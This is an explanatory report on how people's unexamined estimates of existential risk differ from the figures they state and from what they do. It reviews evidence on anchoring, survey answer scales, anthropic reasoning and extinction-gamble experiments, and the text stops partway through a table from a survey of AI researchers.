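# How unexamined estimates of existential risk change when people think about them carefully

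## What an unexamined estimate is and how a change in it is measured

An estimate of existential risk is a judgement of how likely it is that humanity will die out or suffer a disaster from which it never recovers. Some scholars and forecasters publish such estimates as percentages. Most people have never put a number on the risk, and when a researcher asks them for one, their answer tends not to match the way they behave. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two samples of Americans for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% in both. Most people would be alarmed if a doctor told them they had a 5% chance of dying. Yet when one of these samples ranked eight tasks for society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and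 law and order.

The mismatch between the risk people report and how they respond to it is at least forty years old. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than fifty studies of how Americans thought about nuclear war. People in one local survey put the chance of such a war within their lifetimes at one in three on average, and most Americans did not expect to survive one. Fiske observed that these beliefs together amount to roughly a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet the typical respondent seldom worried about nuclear war and took no political action.

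An obvious explanation, and possibly the right one, is that people privately hold a much lower probability than they state, and act on it. To test this, a researcher has to decide carefully what counts as an estimate and when in a person's thinking to record it.

### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for lesser risks, which affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Some forecasting studies ask about a "global catastrophe", meaning the death of more than 10% of living people within five years. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that the field has no universal, precise definition. Two people can therefore give different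 numbers only because they interpret the question differently. Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone. Since existential catastrophe includes extinction, a consistent person's probability for extinction can't be higher than their probability for existential catastrophe.

Since humanity has never gone extinct, nobody can calculate a frequency from past cases. The figures in this field are mostly subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. Rowe and Beard report that almost all scholars of existential risk accept probabilities of this kind, although some policymakers, especially in public health, prefer frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) explain in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that decision theory defines a person's subjective probability by the bets that person would accept. Someone who is only just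 willing to stake $1 to win $19 if an event happens gives the event a probability of 5%. Bets on extinction are of little use because the winner could not collect, so researchers mostly have to ask people for their probabilities. Any procedure that gets a person to state a belief as a probability is called elicitation.

### Three stages of an estimate

The *unexamined estimate* is the probability that a person's behaviour or offhand remarks imply before anyone has asked for a number. The *first answer* is the number they give when first asked. The *considered answer* is the number they give after reflection, argument, debate or a structured procedure.

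Nobody states an unexamined estimate, so an observer has to infer it, and the inference depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. Suppose a householder refuses to pay C for a device that would remove a fraction e of the risk of a fire. The fire has probability p and would cost her L. If she weighs costs against expected benefits, her refusal implies that p × e × L is less than C, so p is less than C/(e × L). For example, refusing to pay $20 for a perfectly reliable device against a $20,000 fire implies a probability below 1 in 1,000. If she thinks the device would prevent only one fire in a hundred, the same refusal implies only that the probability is below 1 in 10.

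Inaction about extinction looks more like the case of the unreliable device. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 92% of American respondents agreed that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. But respondents rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, and that of typical individual citizens at only 3.0. Fiske likewise found no evidence that people expected their own actions to have any effect on nuclear war. Someone who believes that the risk is 5% and that personal effort is futile will behave much like someone who believes the risk is zero.

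People's priorities don't reliably show what probabilities they believe either. Americans gave a median of 30% when asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to be society's very highest priority, and 71% of them named a threshold above their own estimate of the risk. By that standard, someone could believe the risk is 5% and still rank extinction in the middle of their priorities. Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower the threshold in an experiment with 1,000 people. Half of them first considered a risk to a city of one million, which made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see. Their median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, but they gave extinction no higher priority over healthcare, education and other current issues. If people set priorities by comparing a probability with a threshold, lowering the threshold should have raised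 the priority of extinction. The researchers also accept that stated beliefs may differ from the beliefs people really hold, so it remains possible that people privately believe the probability is lower than they say.

People's offhand remarks can suggest the opposite of what their conduct suggests. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive...* reports that one-third of Americans say the world will end within their lifetime. An unexamined estimate may look negligible or enormous depending on which evidence the observer picks, so any claim that it is low needs its own evidence.

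Being asked moves a person from the unexamined estimate to a first answer. Any thinking, instruction or debate that follows moves them from the first answer to the considered one. These effects can go in opposite directions. Suppose someone's conduct implies a probability of 0.01%, they write 5% on a questionnaire, and they settle on 1% after a week's thought. Asking raised the figure five-hundredfold, and thinking then cut it to a fifth. An observer who compared only the 0.01% with the 1% would see a hundredfold rise and might credit it to reflection, even though reflection lowered the estimate.

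Something like this may have happened in another experiment by Coleman and colleagues. They gave some of their 568 participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which involves multiplying the probability of each outcome by its size, and told them to apply it in the questions that followed. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 12% among participants without the training and 5% among those with it. The experiment compared separate groups, so it didn't observe any individual's estimate changing. But if people's conduct implies an estimate near zero, then asking them for a number raised that estimate, and the training lowered it.

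### Anchoring

A first answer can also depend on numbers that have nothing to do with the question. An anchor is a number or other starting point that shifts a later estimate towards it, whether or not it is relevant. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group given the number 10 and 45% in the group given 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

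People can anchor on a number that nobody has given them. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly far enough. People judging how likely something is can anchor on 50% in the same way, since it is a natural place to start.

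Anchoring affects estimates even on questions that people care about. Between 1985 and 1987, Plous asked more than 2,000 people to estimate the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union (*Anchoring and Adjustment*). Before estimating, some said whether the chance was greater or less than 1%, others said whether it was greater or less than 90% (99% in one version), and a third group saw no number. Compared with that third group, people gave lower estimates after seeing the low number and higher estimates after seeing the high one. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor concern about nuclear war seemed to make a difference.

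Later research has confirmed the anchoring effect but found it weaker or absent for incidental numbers, which people see without comparing them with the quantity they are estimating. A survey question such as "is it more or less than 10%?" is therefore more likely to sway an estimate than a page number is. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remains large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. To explain the effect, Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust too little from their starting point, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* disputes this.

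"Implicit probability anchoring" is a label for unexamined estimates and how they shift. Researchers publish the relevant work under the headings of elicitation, anchoring and framing (how wording affects judgement).

### Beliefs that exist already and beliefs built on the spot

If an arbitrary number can move an estimate so easily, there may have been no settled belief for it to distort. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, repeats an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". On one view, a belief exists before anyone asks about it, and elicitation measures it, perhaps with error. On the other view, people often construct the belief while they are answering.

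If people already hold a belief and report it accurately when asked, two questions with the same meaning should get the same answer, apart from random error. Psychologists call this invariance, and it should hold across different wordings of a question and different methods of answering it. If people instead form the belief in response to the question, their answers should shift systematically with wording, method and starting point, and the shifts should be largest on subjects they have rarely considered.

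Much of the evidence against invariance comes from studies of gambling. In a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people a safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24, and a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two bets about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher selling price on the long shot, as Slovic recounts. Choosing and pricing both measure which bet a person values more, and they gave contradictory results.

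Those are preferences, and a probability is a belief, so the result may not carry over. But Tversky and Kahneman found a similar failure for beliefs. They asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people named a value extreme enough that they put the odds against the truth lying beyond it at 9 to 1, a one-in-ten chance. Another group saw the median values and stated the odds themselves. If the two groups' judgements had been consistent, the second group would also have said 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, a one-in-four chance.

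Most work on extinction concerns how bad people think it would be. Schubert (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, describes experiments in which participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority saw a greater difference between the first two than between the last two. Simply reminding participants to consider the long-term consequences reduced that majority, and describing an extraordinarily long and good future reversed it. Schubert suggests that such judgements may be especially unstable partly because most people have not thought much about the question before. Whether estimates of probability are equally unstable is a separate question, though most people have not thought much about those either.

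This evidence does not prove that people have no belief about extinction until someone asks. They may have a belief that the question distorts, as a faulty thermometer misreports a temperature, and a researcher who understood the distortion could correct for it. The Plous survey fits poorly with the simplest form of either view. People who knew or cared more about nuclear war did not resist the anchor better, though they should have whether they were retrieving a belief or building one. A mix of the two views seems most plausible: many people hold a vague belief, such as "unlikely but possible", which fits a wide range of numbers, and the question helps determine which number they give.

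Which of these accounts is right affects how much a considered answer should be trusted. Slovic quotes earlier work with Gregory and Lichtenstein that describes the designers of such surveys as more like architects, who build something defensible, than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. If they are architects, a considered answer can't be justified by its match to some earlier hidden number, so its justification has to come from the quality of the procedure. Economists did eventually eliminate the contradictions between choosing and pricing, but they did so in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are missing from forecasts of extinction.

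### Measuring a change

Researchers can express a change in a probability in percentage points, as a ratio, or in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The choice of measure can make the same change look large or trivial, as these invented cases show.

| Change in estimate | Percentage points | Ratio of new to old | Change in log-odds |
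|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | −5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | −0.05 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 90% to 45% | −45 | 0.5 | −2.40 |

A fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% both halve the estimate and are nearly equal in log-odds, but the first is a hundred times larger in percentage points. In a study that reported only percentage points, the person who began at 0.1% would appear to have hardly changed their estimate.

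Percentage points are the right measure for some purposes, such as counting expected deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5-point fall in the probability of extinction means 400 million fewer expected deaths, and a 0.05-point fall means 4 million fewer. Log-odds are better for measuring how strongly an argument or a piece of evidence affected someone. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, a given piece of evidence changes a person's log-odds by the same amount whatever their starting estimate. Evidence that is twice as likely if no catastrophe is coming should take one person from 10% to about 5.3% and another from 0.1% to about 0.05%. Unlike a proportional change, a change in log-odds is also the same size whether it is measured for extinction or survival. A fall from 10% to 5% halves the chance of extinction but raises the chance of survival only from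 90% to 95%.

The log-odds scale has its own weaknesses. It is undefined at exactly 0% and 100%, so an analyst must drop or alter those answers. It also gives great weight to distinctions that people may not intend. For example, a drop from 0.001% to 0.0001% counts as slightly larger than a drop from 50% to 10%.

For groups, the choice of average also matters, because a few very high answers raise the mean. In the training experiment by Coleman and colleagues, the median with training was less than half the median without it, while the mean was little more than a third lower, at 15% instead of 24%.

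### Forecasts that nobody can score

Researchers can check the calibration of ordinary forecasts by waiting for the outcomes and comparing the stated probabilities with how often the events happen. Tversky and Kahneman did the equivalent for their 24 quantities by looking up the true values. The events to which the first group had in effect given a 10% chance turned out to be true 24% of the time. Researchers can't check estimates of extinction risk this way. Rowe and Beard quote the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said on television in 1983 that theories about the end of the world can't be verified by experiment.

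Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose that one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 5% and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives, the evidence favours the lower figure by 0.999 to 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. Extinction would favour the higher figure by 50 to 1, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts. Any claim that a considered answer is more accurate than a first answer therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

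## Why the unexamined estimate is thought to be low

The belief that people underestimate extinction risk until they think about it rests mostly on research into other subjects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, made an early case for it in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), which considers how ten documented errors of judgement might distort thinking about global disasters. He acknowledged that no experimental literature yet existed on the psychology of existential risk, so he relied on studies of subjects such as flood insurance, student deadlines and people's responses to smoke filling a room.

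Some of these errors affect how likely people think a disaster is, and others affect how much they care about it. The table sorts the main ones this way and shows the direction in which each would plausibly push a judgement about extinction.

| Error | What it distorts | Plausible effect for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: judging by ease of recall | Probability | Lower, unless fiction comes to mind |
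| Hindsight bias: seeing past events as more predictable than they were | Probability | Lower, since the future then seems predictable too |
| Conjunction fallacy: finding a detailed story likelier than a vague one | Probability | Higher after a vivid disaster story, lower after a detailed reassurance |
| Anchoring | Probability | Depends on the anchor |
| Affect heuristic: judging by a general good or bad feeling | Probability | Lower for technologies people like, higher for those they dislike |
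| Confirmation bias: favouring evidence for what one already believes | Probability | Reinforces the existing view |
| Overconfidence | Probability | Closer to 0% or 100% |
| Scope neglect: reacting to a large harm much as to a small one | Concern | Less concern than the death toll warrants |
| Bystander effect: acting less when others are present | Both | Lower estimate, less action |

Several of these biases could raise an estimate as easily as lower it, so the list is better evidence that unexamined estimates are unreliable than that they are low. Yudkowsky himself warned that a person who knows many biases can find one behind any argument they dislike.

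### Memory and experience

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether an English word is more likely to start with R or to have R as its third letter. Most people said it is more likely to start with R. R is more often the third letter, but it is much easier to search one's memory for words by their first letter than by their third.

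The shortcut also seems to affect judgements of danger. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study in which Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly with the coverage in each (0.85 and 0.89).

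Nobody remembers a human extinction, so availability should make one seem unlikely, but mainly to people who think of history when they think about extinction. Many may think of films or scripture instead, and a person can recall an imaginary event as well as a real one. Yudkowsky complained that journalists writing about artificial intelligence cited the *Terminator* films as if they were precedents, and the third of Americans who expect the world to end in their lifetime evidently have some picture of how it might happen. Participants in the 1978 study also overestimated rare causes of death, at least when asked for numbers.

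A second explanation concerns how people learn about rare events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample each one's outcomes as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money. One pair offered an 80% chance of 4 points or a certain 3 points. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the description and 88% of those who sampled. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students who read about a rare outcome tended to choose as if it were more likely than it was, while those who sampled tended to choose as if it were less likely.

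Small samples explain much of the difference. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. In one problem, 18 of 25 students never saw it at all. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones, and a rare event is seldom among the most recent things a person has seen. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

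The same arithmetic applies to disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 95%. Most people who judged such risks only from their own experience would therefore find no sign of them, and nobody's experience can include extinction.

Psychologists disagree about what the button experiment shows about belief. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's proposal that the result comes from sampling error, in which people see too few rare events and draw a reasonable conclusion from what they saw. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error explains only part of the result. If Fox and Hadar are right, people who learn from experience do hold low estimates. But if people also underweight rare events when they know the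 odds, their choices will make their estimates look lower than they are.

People also learn about extinction by reading about asteroids and nuclear arsenals, and reading a description pushed the Israeli students the other way. It is uncertain which influence is stronger, but *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which experience often influenced choices more than a description did, even when people had both. It also cites a review of natural hazards, which found that personal experience strongly affected how people perceived a risk, while the likelihood of the disaster had little effect.

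### Expecting the future to resemble the recent past

People may also expect the world to change slowly and stay within limits they have already seen. Kates, who studied flood plains in 1962, thought that residents and managers treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. Burton and colleagues later found that dams and levees made floods rarer but apparently encouraged people to take fewer precautions. When a flood did come, it caused so much more damage that average yearly losses rose. Yudkowsky infers that a society protected from small hazards will neglect large ones.

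Professional investors make similar mistakes. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics, had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money. In 1998, markets moved in a way that was almost impossible according to its historical model, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day. Yudkowsky gives a simpler example of how a good record can mislead. Each round, an investment has a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It loses an average of $10.20 per round, yet about half of the people who held it for 34 rounds would never see a loss.

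These cases apply only partly to extinction. Flood-plain residents had seen floods and underestimated how bad the next one could be, whereas extinction would be a different kind of event from anything in a person's memory. The expectation of slow change is also correct in almost every year of a person's life, though it is least reliable for new dangers.

### Optimism and the calm of other people

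Optimism might also keep estimates low. Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students who were close to finishing a year-long thesis to predict when they would realistically hand it in, and when they would if everything went as badly as possible. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than their realistic prediction and 7 more than their worst case. In another study, only 45% of students finished a project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people's "best guess" scenarios were indistinguishable from their "best case" ones, which suggests that people forget to allow for trouble when they picture their plans.

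Optimism about oneself often means expecting to be luckier than other people, as when someone thinks they are less likely than average to crash their car. This can't explain a low estimate of extinction risk, because nobody can be safer than average from an event that kills everyone. Other kinds of optimism could lower the estimate, such as picturing a smooth future or thinking wishfully about one's country or species. Yudkowsky suggests that people find extinction so unpleasant to consider that they look harder for reasons to think humanity will survive than for reasons to think it won't. However, people gave gloomy answers about nuclear war in the surveys Fiske reviewed, which would be surprising if they were strongly optimistic. Their unexamined view may still be rosier than those answers.

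People also take cues from one another. Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a room where participants were waiting. Of those waiting alone, 75% reported it. When three participants waited together, someone reported it in only 38% of cases. If each of the three had behaved as people did alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time. Of participants who waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

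Psychologists usually offer two explanations for why people in groups are less likely to respond to an emergency. One is that each person feels less responsible for acting. The other, called pluralistic ignorance, is that each person looks to the others to judge whether there is an emergency, sees them trying to appear calm, and concludes that there isn't one. Only pluralistic ignorance lowers anyone's estimate of the danger. It probably matters more for ambiguous smoke than for another emergency that Latané and Darley staged, in which a student appeared to have a seizure, because a seizure leaves less doubt that something is wrong. Even so, people helped 85% of the time when they were the only bystander and 31% of the time when they were one of five.

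Extinction risk is at least as ambiguous as the smoke in the experiment, so other people's calm could plausibly reassure someone who would otherwise worry. But the experimenters recorded only what people did and never asked them for a probability. It can also be sensible to take reassurance from calm people, who sometimes know more than you do, but it is a mistake to treat their calm as independent evidence when they are calm because you are.

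### Survivors and the clean record

The historical record itself may also be misleading, so that even a careful reader of it would arrive at too low a number. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the record is misleading because observers can only find themselves on planets where no catastrophe has wiped them out.

The example given by Ćirković and colleagues can be put in terms of 200 planets, each with a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some period. Nine eruptions in ten kill all the inhabitants. On average, 100 planets have no eruption, and 10 have one and survive it. Of the 110 planets that still have inhabitants, only 10, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence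 in estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, likewise warn that observers can only discover that their own species has survived so far.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the record is a good guide. The 5.5 figure comes from assuming a probability of 50% and working out what survivors would see. But survivors have to infer the probability from what they see, including their own survival.

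Suppose that a planet's inhabitants look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. The chance of an eruption in each period might be 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Life would have had about a 0.14% chance of lasting all 11 periods in the first case and a 39% chance in the second, so survival favours the lower probability by about 280 to 1. Among surviving planets, however, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common at the higher probability, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues identified. Together, survival and the record still favour the lower probability by about 72 to 1.

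This seems to me the stronger argument,

 although it depends on a disputed view of how people should reason from the fact of their own existence, as Thomas acknowledges. If it is right, people who think extinction from natural causes is unlikely because it hasn't happened yet are reasoning well.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also tested whether survivorship bias could distort this result. In their simplest model it changed the bounds by less than a factor of two, because a species that survived despite a very high risk of extinction would typically have only a short history. They found that the distortion could be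 severe if intelligent observers need a fixed, long time to develop, but considered that implausible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that no such guarantee covers risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological war. The record for these risks is short. Even if nuclear weapons carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would have about a 45% chance of surviving 80 years of them. Anyone who takes humanity's 200,000 years of survival as reassurance about an 80-year-old danger will therefore reach an estimate that the evidence can't support.

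### Choices when the risk is known

None of this measures what people believe about extinction before anyone asks. Researchers have tried to get closer by watching people make choices that involve something like extinction. Maier and colleagues had 157 participants choose 100 times between a safe lottery, with a 50% chance of winning a penny, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of winning 10p and a 5% chance of "extinction", which ended all further earnings. In one version of the experiment, extinction also wiped out what participants had already won, while in the other they kept it.

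The best strategy for participants who keep their winnings is to play safe for 56 rounds and then choose the risky lottery every time, since by then they have less future income to lose. Participants who stand to lose everything should take more risk at first and become more cautious as their winnings grow. People roughly followed both patterns. Halfway through, they chose the risky lottery an estimated 47% of the time when they could keep their winnings and 10% when they could not. When they could keep their winnings, 23% survived to the end, compared with 10% under the best strategy, so they were too cautious. In the other version, 57% survived, not significantly different from the 67% expected under the best strategy.

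These participants did not behave as if a small chance of extinction were zero. But the instructions gave them the probability, so their choices show how people use a given probability, not what they would have estimated themselves. The experiment is more useful as a test of whether an observer could infer people's beliefs from their choices. A participant with 50p at stake and one round left, who cares only about average winnings, should refuse the risky lottery only if she thinks the chance of extinction is above about 8%. A more cautious participant might refuse it even though she knows the chance is 5%, and an observer who assumed she cared only about average winnings would wrongly conclude that she thinks it is above about 8%.

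Later experiments found more such mismatches. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants faced a risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10% per round, and each £0.02 they spent halved the risk for that round. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. In three experiments with the gambling task, *Decision making under extinction risk* found that people chose sensible general strategies but chased losses and gave too little thought to the future earnings they were risking.

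*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) studied how people divide money between several risks. Its 2,072 American participants played the director of an organisation with $100 million to spend on preventing three independent disasters. For each disaster, they saw its probability and how much the full budget would reduce it. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen.

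Humanity has to survive every disaster, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one, which makes the best allocation of money hard to guess. Suppose the chance of surviving one disaster is 4% and another 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%, though it looks like a far bigger improvement. Other things being equal, the most money should go to the deadliest risk.

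Participants spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In a model that Elga and colleagues fitted to the first experiment, people gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight that the best allocations required. They gave about four-fifths of the required weight to how well each risk responded to spending. Describing the problem in terms of survival did not help, and neither did doing part of the calculation for them.

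These participants had the right probabilities but used them badly, so an observer who assumed they were spending optimally would wrongly conclude that they thought the deadliest disasters less deadly than the instructions stated. Many of the disasters in the experiment were far more likely than anyone estimates extinction within a year to be, so the result may not apply to very small risks. Still, if people neglect a high probability printed in front of them, their neglect of extinction in everyday life is weak evidence that they think it improbable.

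### What inaction can reveal

People's spending is a poor guide to probability even for familiar dangers. Yudkowsky cites a study by Carson and Mitchell of how much people would pay to remove a risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Anyone who assumed that payment was proportional to perceived risk would have underestimated the increase by a factor of about 150.

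Low concern about extinction can have the same effect as a low estimate of its probability, because someone who gives little weight to the loss of future generations has less reason to act at any given probability. Warren (2019) reports in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* that most people surveyed by Schubert and colleagues thought extinction would be bad and that humanity should prevent it. But without prompting to think about the long term, most did not see it as uniquely bad.

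Discounting, which gives less weight to more distant harms, lowers the incentive further. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a disaster 50 years from now counts for about 9% as much as the same disaster today. If an observer infers a person's estimate of such a risk from their inaction, without allowing for discounting, the inferred estimate may be more than ten times too low. Inferring probabilities from market prices is difficult for a similar reason.

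Helplessness, which both Coleman and colleagues and Fiske found to be common, weakens the inference further. So does free-riding, which means leaving others to pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose a programme needs $100 from each of 100 million people and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. One woman thinks the risk is 50% and values her own life at $10 million. The whole programme would lower her chance of dying by five percentage points, which is worth $500,000 to her, but her own $100 would buy a hundred-millionth of that reduction, worth half a cent. If she considers only her own interests, she will refuse to pay, just as she would if she thought the risk was one in a million.

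## How the answer scale moves the number

The probabilities people give depend on the form in which they are asked to answer. In one study, a group of college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the researchers later gave the same people a list of rare events and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

### Surveys of the public

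*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a 2018 survey in which 395 Americans typed in their estimates of the percentage chance of human extinction over three periods. The median answers were 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. The 100-year figure is the same as the median Coleman and colleagues found. Some participants read that humans would "go extinct" and others that they would "be wiped out", but the wording made no significant difference.

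Despite that agreement, the public may not have a settled opinion, because other surveys have produced very different numbers. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked about extinction within 50 years. The highest median was 1%. The lowest was 0.0001% or 0.00001% (the 2018 write-up gives both figures), so the medians differed by a factor of at least 10,000. Yet the surveys with the highest and lowest medians used the same wording, and each had more than 200 participants.

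In 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia about the next 100 years. Of these, 24% put the chance of extinction at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey.

These surveys offered different answer options. Greenberg's participants chose from 18, six of which were below 1%. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". Someone who chose by the labels could therefore report a 20% chance of extinction while meaning only that it was slightly possible. The surveys also differed in their samples and dates, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the options.

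Estimates for a single cause vary too. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. The college graduates gave a median of 2% for the same event when they first answered.

Many people may never have considered extinction from AI before a survey mentions it. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. It estimated that 9% of the British public would mention AI. When the polling company YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI, even though they seem to have picked only about two causes each. Perhaps people don't think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it, or they worry that naming it would look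 silly. If the first explanation is right, asking people for the probability of extinction from AI helps create the belief that the question is meant to measure.

### What a median hides

The 2018 survey shows how unevenly people use a percentage scale.

| Period | Answered 0% | Between 0% and 1% | Answered 1% | 50% or more | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 34% | 5% | 19% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
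| 100 years | 20% | 4% | 12% | 13% | 5% | 16% |
| 500 years | 7% | 3% | 9% | 30% | 20% | 29% |

Hardly anyone gave an answer between 0% and 1%, although that range includes most of the probabilities that separate a serious risk from a negligible one. The lack of answers there seems natural on a percentage scale, where the range is only one point wide. But on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, the distance from 0.0001% to 1% is twice the distance from 1% to 100%.

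The researcher suspected that many of the zeros came from people rounding to the nearest whole number. One reader of the study suggested that people who think extinction is very unlikely enter 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million might enter 1% and still be confident, because they are sure that extinction is very unlikely. Participants rated their confidence in their estimates from 0 to 100. This could explain why the most common rating was 100 for all three periods, even though 49 participants mentioned, without being asked, that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

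The medians for the three periods also don't match a constant risk. If the risk were constant, a 5% chance over 100 years would mean about 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. The 500-year median was close to 23%, but the 50-year median was less than half of 2.5%. People may believe that most of this century's danger comes late, or they may use 1% to mean "not soon".

Greenberg's surveys show a more serious problem with medians. His medians varied at least 10,000-fold, while the means ranged only from 11% to 18%, as did the share of people who put the chance of extinction at 50% or more. This may be because people fall into two groups, those who consider extinction practically impossible and those who consider it a real possibility. When the groups are about the same size, a few people's answers can move the median from one group to the other.

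Suppose that 48 people out of 100 answer 0.0001%, ten answer 1% and the rest give higher numbers. The median is 1%. If four of those who said 1% had said 0.0001% instead, the median would be 0.0001%, but the mean would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. Readers who saw only the medians could conclude that public opinion had fallen by a factor of 10,000, even though 96 of the 100 people had given the same answer.

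The mean has the opposite weakness. It depends mostly on the highest estimates and barely changes whether someone answers 0.1% or one in a billion. To see both the high and the low estimates clearly, readers need all the answers plotted on a logarithmic scale, with the zeros counted separately because that scale can't show them.

### AI researchers and the wording of the question

People with technical training also give inconsistent answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what this report calls an existential catastrophe. Others answered one of two narrower versions of the question.

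| Cause of the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
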